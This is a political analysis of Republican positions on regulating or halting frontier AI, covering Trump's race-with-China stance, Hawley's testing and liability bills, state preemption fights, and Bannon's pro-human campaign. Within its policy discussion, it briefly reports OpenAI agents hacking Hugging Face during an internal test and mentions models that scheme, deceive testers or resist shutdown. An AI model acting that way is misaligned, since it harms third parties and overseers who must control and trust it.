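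Republican politicians have only partly followed Trump. Johnson did so within a day, but Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with a Democrat on mandatory testing, and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally, said that development must slow down. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk". None of them had endorsed a halt. So far Trump's stance has kept Republicans from supporting a ban but not from supporting frontier rules, which would be easier for a determined president to prevent.

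Trump's hold on Republicans also weakens with time. Johnson loses the speakership in January 2027, and senators who won full terms in 2026 won't face voters again until 2032, almost four years after Trump leaves office. He can still ruin a Republican in a primary, as he has many times. But he hasn't made AI a test of loyalty as he did the 2020 election result, and backing an audit requirement is much less risky for a politician than voting to impeach him was.

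It is less clear how far voters follow Trump. He has moved Republican opinion before, as when the party's voters turned against free trade agreements while he was campaigning against them in 2016. But some of his supporters booed him in 2021 when he recommended Covid vaccines, whose development he regarded as one of his great achievements. Voters seem to take a leader's word on subjects they know little about, but resist it when they already have strong feelings or hear the opposite from people they trust.

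Republican voters may or may not follow Trump on AI. Many had yet to form a view of his AI policy in September, so there were plenty he might persuade. But that month's polls don't show that his dismissals made Republican voters calmer, though two weeks is a short time to judge by. AI also resembles vaccines in that people form views of it partly from their own experience, including their jobs, their children and nearby data centers, as well as from politicians.

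### The race with China

The strongest reason for Trump's stance, which doesn't depend on loyalty to him, is that AI may give the leading country military and economic advantages large enough to dictate terms to the others. If America stops and China doesn't, China will be that country. A unilateral halt would then be dangerous however real the other risks are, because the world would still get superintelligence, a little later and from a government with fewer scruples. People who accept the warnings about AI can also accept this argument, and Amodei does, at least in part.

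Trump's own remarks weaken the argument against slowing down. On September 29 he said that America was "leading by a lot". A country with a big lead can give up some of it and still be ahead, and Amodei wanted governments to work out how much. The race is a reason against slowing down only if the lead is small, or if even a large one can vanish quickly. A large lead could plausibly vanish quickly when AI is helping to build AI, but researchers are frightened by that same speed.

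"Whoever wins AI, wins" also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built, so it can't rebut the argument that control could be lost. If a superintelligent system escaped an American company's control, the United States would have won nothing, and China would be no better off. Trump replies that this will not happen.

The introduction to the AI Action Plan, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), compares AI to the space race. Trump says that AI has no "second place". He may be right, but the comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons for two decades after America beat it to the Moon.

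The race with China is a strong objection to America halting alone. It is a weaker objection to a test that delays a release by a few weeks, and weaker still to a halt that both countries adopt and can verify. Verification would be very hard, since each side would have to know what the other was doing in its data centers. The plan's proposal to track the location of advanced chips would help, though its purpose was to keep them out of China. Trump also agreed with Xi on a channel for incidents while saying he saw no need to cooperate, so he doesn't rule out dealing with China on AI.

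The research organization RAND has suggested a position between racing and stopping. As Jack Clark summarizes it in *Import AI 473*, America should spend money now on keeping its options open, since nobody knows how the next stage will unfold. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject, but the advice would make sense to a Republican who cares mainly about national power. It would mean preparing the ability to slow down without promising to use it, which neither Trump nor the supporters of a ban have proposed.

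The race with China gives Republicans a good reason to refuse a unilateral halt, but only a weak one to refuse any other measure. Thune and Moran ended up with roughly this view. It also suggests that a Republican could one day support a halt if it resulted from a hard bargain with Beijing.

### The suspicion that safety rules protect big companies

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a serious position, and many people on the left share it. Safety rules have costs that are no lower for small companies. Anthropic, which was expecting a valuation of more than $2 trillion, could easily pay for audits, risk reports and resident evaluators, but the same requirements might put a startup out of business. Regulators also need experts to design the tests, and the best-informed ones work or used to work for the companies that will have to pass them.

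Open-weight models make the problem worse. Their developers publish them for anyone to download, run and alter, and nobody can then recall or switch off the copies. A law requiring a working kill switch could therefore outlaw these models even if no legislator intended that. They are also the main alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and the AI Action Plan praised them because they free startups from dependence on a closed provider. Such a safety law could remove the cheapest competition to the companies that asked for it.

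Sacks suspected that the companies had a further motive for wanting regulation. He wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He did not explain how regulation would help, but a company that has met a federal standard can tell a court that it took reasonable care.

Trump's version of the charge is harder to defend. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and treated their calls for it as evidence of a hoax. But if the rules would bankrupt the big companies, as Trump says, then Sacks is wrong that the companies want them as protection from competition.

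Some of the evidence also fits regulatory capture poorly. According to Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the government to help them pace AI progress. They came from the leading companies and from newer ones such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which would be hurt by rules designed to shut out newcomers. Many of the signers own shares, but that would normally give them an interest in selling more AI sooner. Those who oppose rules have the same interest. Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and has a financial reason to want it to continue.

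Sacks also suggested that companies slow themselves down. OpenAI did so on September 28, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. But according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that same day that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside OpenAI months before the hacking started. Voluntary pauses therefore depend on whether managers choose to take such concerns seriously. Even an honest company that stops alone only prevents its own accident. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model three months later, the public has gained three months and the careful company has lost its customers. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it is the usual reason for having a law.

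The administration's own solution is even more open to the suspicion of regulatory capture. Six of the most powerful companies in the industry agreed to police themselves, choose their own auditors and report to their own boards, and Trump promised to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee them.

The risk of regulatory capture thus mainly affects how lawmakers should write frontier rules. They can reduce it by exempting small developers, paying for independent testers and refusing to give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for passing a test. The risk is a much weaker argument against a halt. A ban on more capable models would hurt the leading companies most, since their value depends on the next model, and it would let everyone else catch up. A Republican who distrusts both regulators and large technology companies might find a ban easier to accept than a licensing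 agency staffed by former Anthropic employees. A ban would still require some regulators, because somebody would have to decide which models count as more capable.

### Vance, Rubio and the chance of a reversal

The next Republican nominee could change the party's position more easily than Congress can, and two of the likeliest contenders helped create its current position. Of the two, Vance has been more consistent. Stokel-Walker, writing a month after the midterms, called him "the AI accelerationist who doesn't trust Silicon Valley" and noted that his attitude had changed little since Paris. At the White House in September, he again said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). As a member of the Super Intelligence Force, he will share the blame if something goes badly wrong.

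A sitting vice president also has trouble disagreeing with his president. In 1968 Hubert Humphrey waited until the end of September to distance himself from Lyndon Johnson's war in Vietnam, and narrowly lost the election. Vance would have a similar problem in 2028, except that most of the Republicans who choose the nominee still admire Trump.

But Vance could turn against the AI companies without giving up anything he believes about corporations or workers. He opposes regulation because he thinks it would entrench the biggest companies, and he dislikes unchecked corporate power in general. He has also said that AI will never replace human beings. If it starts to replace them in large numbers, he can say that the companies broke the bargain. That argument leads to liability, protection for workers and perhaps breaking up large companies. It doesn't lead naturally to a halt in AI development,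 because Vance also believes that restrictions on American companies would help Beijing.

Rubio's name is on the AI Action Plan, and in The White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) he called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". But he said this as a member of Trump's government, and AI has never been central to his career in the way foreign policy has. He has no record of attacking people who warn about AI that compares with Trump's or Sacks's. As Secretary of State, he could also say more credibly than most that circumstances had changed and that a verified agreement with China now served American interests better than a race. His whole reason for going fast is the race, so an agreement that ended it would remove that reason.

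Trump is the least bound of the three by his past positions. He tried to ban TikTok in 2020 and later rescued it. He called bitcoin a scam in 2021 and promised three years later to make America the crypto capital of the planet. Few of his voters held either change against him. He already has what he would need to change position on AI: his 2024 warning, the two-week ban on Anthropic's models, the accord's sentence about future laws, and the channel to Xi. He could present almost any new restriction as a deal only he could have made.

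He has strong reasons not to. He has staked much of his economic record on AI investment and the stock market gains that came with it, and wealthy technology investors who want fast AI development are among his most important backers. He also seems to believe the race story, and was telling a simple form of it before he had any AI policy. The November defeat changed these incentives less than its size would suggest, because AI decided so few elections. The public was plainly angry about data centers, but he had already made the companies promise help with energy costs and local schools, while predicting that the centers would soon be "very popular".

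So the administration may well adopt binding tests for frontier models before 2029, especially after another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A halt would probably require a disaster with American victims, or an offer from Xi that Trump could present as a victory. If Trump did back a halt, many of the undecided Republicans would likely follow him, and Democrats who had spent two years attacking him for recklessness would have to decide whether to support his ban on superintelligence.

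## Josh Hawley and other Republicans in office who want limits

Most Republicans who disagreed with Trump about AI in 2026 did so quietly, but Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri did so in speeches, hearings and several bills with Democrats. He is a Trump ally on most other subjects. A lawyer and conservative Christian, he became known for attacking social media companies. He is probably the Republican in Congress most likely to demand a halt to AI development, though so far he has asked for much less.

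### The speech on workers and human dignity

On September 4, 2025, Hawley spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He began with the story of Gilgamesh, a king in an ancient Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a serpent. Hawley's moral was that people are "creatures, not deities". He accused the "tech barons" of repeating the king's mistake by embracing transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits.

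Hawley argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. In his view, transhumanists deny that worth by wanting to leave behind the bodily labor that farmers and construction workers live by, and AI threatens that liberty by giving more power to companies that already have too much. He expected driverless vehicles to put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly, followed by factory, restaurant and bank workers.

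Hawley made four demands. First, he wanted a right to meaningful work, with most jobs reserved for people. He said only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. Second, he wanted Americans to own their data and be able to sue companies that take it. Third, he wanted "guardrails" that would require companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, the government to inspect all frontier systems, and chatbots to meet strict standards for children. Fourth, he wanted Congress to leave the states free to pass their own AI laws.

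Hawley's speech makes two objections to AI, which would lead to different laws. The first is religious: if it is wrong for people to try to become gods, then building superintelligence may be wrong whoever owns it, and a ban follows fairly naturally. The second is that a few rich men will use AI to rule everyone else and take their work. Lawmakers can address that by restraining the owners, as all four demands do. Hawley did not mention that an AI system might escape its owners' control, which is the main fear of the people who want a halt. He ended by comparing AI to aircraft, nuclear power and the internet, which society kept but limited.

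Some conservatives thought Hawley was wrong to focus on transhumanism. A writer in The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" that conservatives were inflating because they missed having communism to oppose. Hawley had already partly answered this objection by saying that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That answer is enough for his argument about jobs, because a trucker replaced by AI is out of work whatever the software's owner believes. It gives less support to his religious argument, which could justify a ban but depends on what AI's builders intend. Fellow conservatives also found the religious argument the easiest part of the speech to dismiss.

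### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hawley was reviving a threshold from Biden's executive order, which had used it to decide which developers must report their safety tests. Trump had revoked that order eight months earlier.

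Under the bill, the Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days. Every developer of a covered system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The department would test for loss of control, for use as a weapon by foreign enemies, and for "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. Developers would then receive a formal report on the risks.

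A developer that refused to take part could not legally release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, so for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, the ban on release matters far more.

But the 2025 bill gives nobody the power to block a release because of test results. If a model deceives its testers and resists a shutdown, the department can record this and recommend ways to contain the model, but a company that has cooperated can still put it on sale the next day. Public embarrassment, a lawsuit or a new act of Congress might stop the release. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published an outline for AI legislation that included licenses for advanced models. A regulator can refuse a license, so the 2025 bill left out a power Hawley had once supported.

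The ban on release also doesn't cover internal use, where many researchers see the greatest danger. The bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one hasn't deployed it. OpenAI hadn't deployed its agents either when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would have required OpenAI to share information about those models, because a developer's duties begin when it takes steps toward a training run, but it wouldn't have stopped the test.

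The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that get around human control. It doesn't ban superintelligence, but it would have the Energy Department study how likely it is and propose options for "preventing or managing" its development, including "potential nationalization", or a government takeover of the work. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

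The bill would make a later halt easier, because a government that already has the model weights, test results and a written plan could impose one faster than a government starting from nothing. But the bill could equally lead to a licensing system or a state-run superintelligence project, which is roughly the opposite of what supporters of a ban want.

Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* had one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republican ones that November, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science bills. But the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, later posted a long draft bill in which one title has the same section headings as the program in Hawley's bill.

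### The investigation of OpenAI and liability for rogue agents

In September 2026, alarm over AI gave Hawley a second chance. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that he and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders to press for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Speaker Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. When Blumenthal asked colleagues to support the bill on September 30, they still hadn't voted on it.

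Hawley had more freedom as chairman of a Senate subcommittee that formally covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and he used the position to open an investigation of OpenAI. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, he sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, with answers due by October 1, and called the company's conduct "reckless". Altman declined to testify at the September 30 hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

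Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) shows how isolated Hawley was among Republicans in the debate. He argued that an AI agent is a product, so people who make one recklessly should be liable for the damage if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but also didn't want to fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to Hawley, asking about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. The senators who asked for mandatory safety standards were Democrats.

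That week, Hawley and Chris Murphy, another Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, people who run an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to jail.

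The bill deals with a problem in current law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that legislators wrote hacking laws for human criminals, so a prosecutor may have to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to attack Hugging Face. Under Hawley's standard, a prosecutor could point out that OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill and therefore knew they had some. The argument would then be over whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. Ohm wanted strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm however careful it was.

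Liability can slow a company down. Insurers and lawyers may insist on more tests before a launch, and the threat of prison makes people more careful. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a libertarian critic complained that an earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, which would let people sue over harm from AI products, would set back American AI and the economy. But a company that is confident in its precautions can keep building under any of these bills. Liability also works only if someone is left to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it suits the break-in at Hugging Face much better than the catastrophe that Hubinger and Coxon fear. A company can't compensate anyone for human extinction, and it may not expect to have to pay.

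Hawley's own witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked the government to slow the rush toward self-improving AI and to move computing power away from automated AI research. That would have been a partial halt, and Hawley's bill includes nothing like it. He has supported compulsory inspections, lawsuits, prison for executives and jobs reserved for humans. Some of these measures would alarm AI companies, but all of them allow a company that complies to train a more capable model.

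### The Senate vote on state AI laws

A senator risks little by giving speeches and introducing bills that the party won't bring to a vote. The fight over preemption was riskier, because Republicans who wanted limits on AI had to defeat their own leaders.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws into Trump's large tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas wrote the Senate version, which used federal broadband money to pressure states into accepting the ban. Hawley attacked it for weeks, as did Steve Bannon outside Congress. Blackburn, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the ban to five years and spared some laws on children and artists. A day later she abandoned the compromise and offered an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban. The Senate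 adopted the amendment early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin exaggerates the size of the revolt. Cruz voted to remove his own ban once he knew he had lost, and dozens of Republicans who had been content with it did the same because they saw no reason to be on the losing side. Republicans held 53 seats and needed 50 votes plus the vice president's, so four determined defectors were enough to defeat the ban if every Democrat opposed it.

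The Republicans who rebelled against the federal ban on state AI laws talked about child safety, artists, pornography and states' rights rather than superintelligence. In his conference speech, Hawley boasted that "we killed it on the Senate floor" and called the ban a betrayal of federalism "in the name of Big Tech". Its defeat did protect laws on frontier AI, though mostly ones that Democratic states would write. California and New York both adopted safety requirements for frontier developers later in 2025, which a federal ban could have blocked.

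Republican leaders tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. With Trump's public support, they tried to attach the ban to the yearly defense bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump then bypassed Congress by signing an executive order on December 11. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order works mostly through the threat of lawsuits and lost money.

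By June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads House work on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override applied to laws on AI development and was part of a federal framework, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As of July, Congress had not agreed on a framework, and state laws still applied.

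Within about a year, the preemption proposal had shrunk from ten years with no federal rules in return to three years with some. The change reasonably shows what the Republican rebels and the Democrats could win together. With Democrats in control of both houses from January 2027, the original version has no chance of passing, and anyone who wants preemption will have to accept federal rules in exchange.

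The fight over banning state AI laws showed only that a small group of Republicans can block something Trump and the industry want if Democrats are united. To pass a law halting AI development, the same group would need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Blocking the ban on state laws also appealed to many kinds of conservatives, but a federal ban on training AI models would offend several of them, especially those who distrust Washington more than they distrust Silicon Valley.

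### DeSantis, other governors and Mike Rogers

Republican governors had the most direct reason to oppose preemption, because it would have taken power from them. In June 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in asking Congress to drop the ten-year ban. Spencer Cox of Utah also defended states' right to regulate AI.

Ron DeSantis of Florida went furthest. He called the attempt to strip states of the power to regulate AI a subsidy to big technology companies, and in December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida that would have let parents control what chatbots say to their children, barred AI from acting as a licensed therapist, and stopped insurers from using AI alone to deny claims. A companion proposal would have let towns refuse data centers and kept households from paying for the centers' electricity. In the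 regular session of 2026, Florida's Senate passed a version of the bill of rights, but the House, where Republicans have a large majority, didn't take it up.

All of this concerns effects that voters can see, and none of it would slow frontier development. DeSantis leaves office in January 2027 and may run for president again. He has shown that a governor can attack AI companies from the right and defy the White House on AI without becoming an outcast. It's unclear whether Republican voters would reward him for it, because he hasn't run for office since losing the 2024 nomination to Trump.

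Mike Rogers, in his Senate campaign in Michigan, talked about a halt more than any of the governors did. When a reporter asked about his policy on data centers in August 2026, he replied, "I think we need to take a pause, probably" (Cama, 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*). He meant a pause in building data centers, and he wanted people's questions answered first.

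In September, Rogers also called for slower AI development, following his opponent. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee, had called for a pause a few days earlier and said the country was at a "break glass moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers' existential warning in call for AI pause*. Rogers moved toward El-Sayed's position without adopting it, and his call included no bill, deadline or legal limit. His statement is better evidence about Michigan than about Republicans. In a competitive race against a critic of AI, Rogers, a Trump ally, didn't think he could defend the president's position as it stood.

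### How many Republicans have sponsored limits

Four Republicans in Congress had put their names to bills on frontier AI or rogue agents by the autumn of 2026. A Democrat had also signed on to each bill.

| Republican | Democratic partner | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley | Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Make developers of the largest models submit to federal testing |
| Sen. Josh Hawley | Sen. Chris Murphy | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents |
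| Sen. Josh Hawley | Sen. Dick Durbin | Let people sue over harm from AI products |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran | Rep. Ted Lieu | Require a kill switch and let the government order a shutdown |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte | Rep. Lori Trahan | Create a federal framework for regulating AI |
| Rep. Mike Lawler | Rep. Josh Gottheimer | Set standards for spotting and cutting off AI agents on a network |

The figure is a minimum, because Congress produces many AI bills and few of them attract attention. It also depends on definitions. Lawler's bill is a borderline case, since it helps organizations defend their own networks and requires little of the companies that train the models. "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," he said at a press conference described in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026). A broader count would add Thune, for the testing plan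 he was working on with Klobuchar, and Blackburn, for her draft, bringing the total to six of roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, or about 2%.

The number of Republicans who have sponsored a halt appears to be zero.

Moran's bill comes closest. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that defied the order would pay up to $20 million a day. Hawley's testing bill includes no such power. But Moran's bill applies to one model at a time and only once an emergency has begun, and the company could keep training its next model.

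Support for a kill switch extended beyond its sponsors. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee that handles most technology bills, favored one. Jimmy Patronis of Florida did too, while also telling Fox News that AI would cure cancer. He doubted that Congress had the expertise to guide a new technology. A kill switch would appeal to a cautious Republican because it sounds tough, imposes no burden unless something goes wrong, and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how capable AI may become.

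The organizations that might reward a Republican for breaking with Trump were asking for the same kind of measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson runs, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", and the Alliance for Secure AI said it closed a gap in the law. A Republican who sponsors frontier rules can therefore expect praise and perhaps help from well-organized groups. If he sponsored a halt, he would anger the industry and the president and be taking the same side as Bernie Sanders.

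### Whether a few voices have any leverage

Hawley's critics can fairly say that he has a public platform but no following among Republicans in Congress. His main bill attracted no Republican co-sponsor in its first weeks, and his colleagues on the subcommittee answered his warnings by talking about China. In the House, Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency", and Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of using government to suppress competition. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject was too complex to act on before the end of the year. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship in January, and with it the power to call hearings.

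According to Politico, as relayed in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), Hawley could help write AI legislation in 2027 whichever party won the midterms, because he had repaired alliances with Democrats that broke after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Democrats can now pass a bill through the House by themselves, but they need Republican votes to override a veto, and a president finds it harder to veto a bill that has prominent supporters in his own party. Hawley is well placed to be such a supporter because he won a second term in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, almost two years after Trump's term ends.

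The Republicans' heavy loss in November 2026 should weaken Trump's hold on the party somewhat, but it could easily strengthen his hold on House Republicans. A wave election first unseats Republicans in competitive districts, who have the most reason to distance themselves from the president. Those who remain tend to hold safe seats, where the danger is a primary challenger endorsed by Trump. The 2025 vote isn't much of a precedent for defying him either, because Trump had not yet made preemption a personal cause that summer and mainly wanted the tax bill passed.

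A Republican can support rules for frontier AI without openly defying Trump. Obernolte, who warned of a possible "Chernobyl moment", said that he took Trump's remarks as an attack on excessive regulation and agreed with them. Thune praised Trump's approach and called for "light touch" rules. Parties usually abandon a sitting leader's position by reinterpreting it in this way. Republicans can use this approach to support audits and kill switches, but not a halt, because a ban on training more capable models can't be presented as light regulation.

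Hawley has been trying to change the party's thinking more directly. In 2026 he spoke about AI to about 500 people at the annual gala of American Compass, a populist-right think tank. According to one account of the evening, which the group recommends on its website, American Compass has deep ties to Vance and Rubio, and Hawley sees AI as a binary choice for Republicans. That audience matters more to him than his subcommittee does, because some of the guests may staff the next Republican administration.

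Hawley might also go further and support a ban on superintelligence, which wouldn't contradict anything he has said. He already believes that the law should reserve some work for humans, that the builders of AI want to play God, and that the government should have a plan for "preventing" superintelligence. Political calculation and conviction probably both hold him back. He thinks that AI can make workers more productive if the right people control it, and he is nearly as hostile to China as Scott is. In early 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. As long as he believes that China would continue alone, he has a reason not to support a ban.

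## Steve Bannon and the pro-human campaign on the right

Steve Bannon has a large following outside Congress, but unlike Josh Hawley, who has few followers in the Senate, he can't introduce bills or vote on them. He ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign, served as White House chief strategist until August 2017, and now hosts *War Room*, a daily show popular with Trump's most committed supporters. He is probably the best-known opponent of the AI companies on the populist right, the Republicans who distrust large corporations and put workers, families and nation first.

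### The case Bannon and Joe Allen make against AI

Bannon's objection is partly religious. Salon (2025) reported that he has called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, the one unforgivable sin in the Gospels. He has also compared Elon Musk and other technology billionaires to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, told Salon that the horsemen were a figure of speech but that Bannon meant the charge of blasphemy much more literally.

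Allen supplied much of the theory. He worked as a concert rigger before he became a writer, and his book *Dark Aeon* is about transhumanism and AI. *The Theocracy of Machines*, an introduction to one of his broadcasts in the Christian magazine Salvo, describes the danger as "a new spiritual order in which humans must ultimately submit to machines". Allen thinks Christians in particular should object, because transhumanists put human invention above God's creation. But he has never been convinced that AI will ruin everyone. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he finds the warnings of the people he calls "doomers" compelling enough to build a movement on, even if they exaggerate. He thinks AI could work exactly as its makers intend and still be an evil.

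Bannon also despises the people who run the industry. In a November 2025 broadcast transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025), he said they had never accomplished anything and added, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything." This seems inconsistent with the fear that they are about to build something smarter than everyone, though they could be able to build it and still be too foolish to control it.

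His other reasons are more conventionally political. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, which relays an ABC News report, quotes him as saying AI could "crush the working class". He expected Republicans to lose both the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election because of Trump's enthusiasm for AI. As a nationalist, he also thinks American companies are handing technology to China while making Americans dependent on a few rich men.

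### A signature for a ban and a campaign for rules

On October 22, 2025, Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the Future of Life Institute says should be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, among the other signers. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also supported the statement. Other signers included Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

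The Statement reverses the usual burden of proof by barring anyone from building superintelligence until others are satisfied that it is safe. It doesn't explain how anyone would measure a scientific consensus, who would enforce the ban, or when a model in training becomes illegal. Those omissions helped a very mixed group agree, but they also mean a signer could later reject almost any actual bill without contradicting the Statement.

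Bannon asked for less when he addressed Trump directly. In May 2026 he was one of more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter comparing powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation. "The letter lays out [that] we must have mandatory testing and government approval," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This would still go further than Hawley's testing bill, which doesn't let officials block a release because of a bad result. Even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. But the signers wanted approval before deployment, so companies could still train stronger models and use them internally without it. Refusing every application would stop sales and perhaps, in time, the investment that pays for development, but nothing in the letter suggests that anyone intended this.

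Bannon's next big appearance was on September 15, 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in a Washington hotel. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*. The assembly took its name from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people as workers, decision-makers, caregivers and companions. More than 900 people, including Bannon, and 313 organizations have signed it. Faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organizations contributed, according to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the organizers' announcement.

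Bernie Sanders spoke first and promoted his plan to ban superintelligence. Bannon spoke next and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk", according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Sanders and Bannon agreed that a few billionaires had too much power. Bannon accused AI executives of wanting to keep the profits and "socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts.

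Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted a law and a treaty in which Trump and Xi would pause advanced AI. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to slow AI down and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." He also wanted to cut China off from American AI rather than make a treaty with it. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him as saying that America must "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips.

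Bannon has endorsed a ban on superintelligence and wants AI to slow down, but he has pressed the president to adopt a set of rules for frontier AI and hasn't campaigned for a general halt. His preference for executive action is fairly realistic, since Trump had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market that June without asking Congress. But the next president can quickly cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, so a prohibition meant to last until scientists agree would need a more durable legal basis.

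### Humans First and the money behind it

The May letter came from Humans First, the main organization trying to turn this outlook into a movement. Its chair is Amy Kremer, who organized some of the earliest protests of the Tea Party, the conservative revolt against government spending that began in 2009. She later helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Her record makes it hard for Trump's supporters to accuse her of disloyalty.

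Allen discussed the idea for Humans First in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group. Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money. The group started with a left wing and a right wing. At a meeting in a New York church hall that March, described in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Allen represented the Trump side, and one of the organizers came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump.

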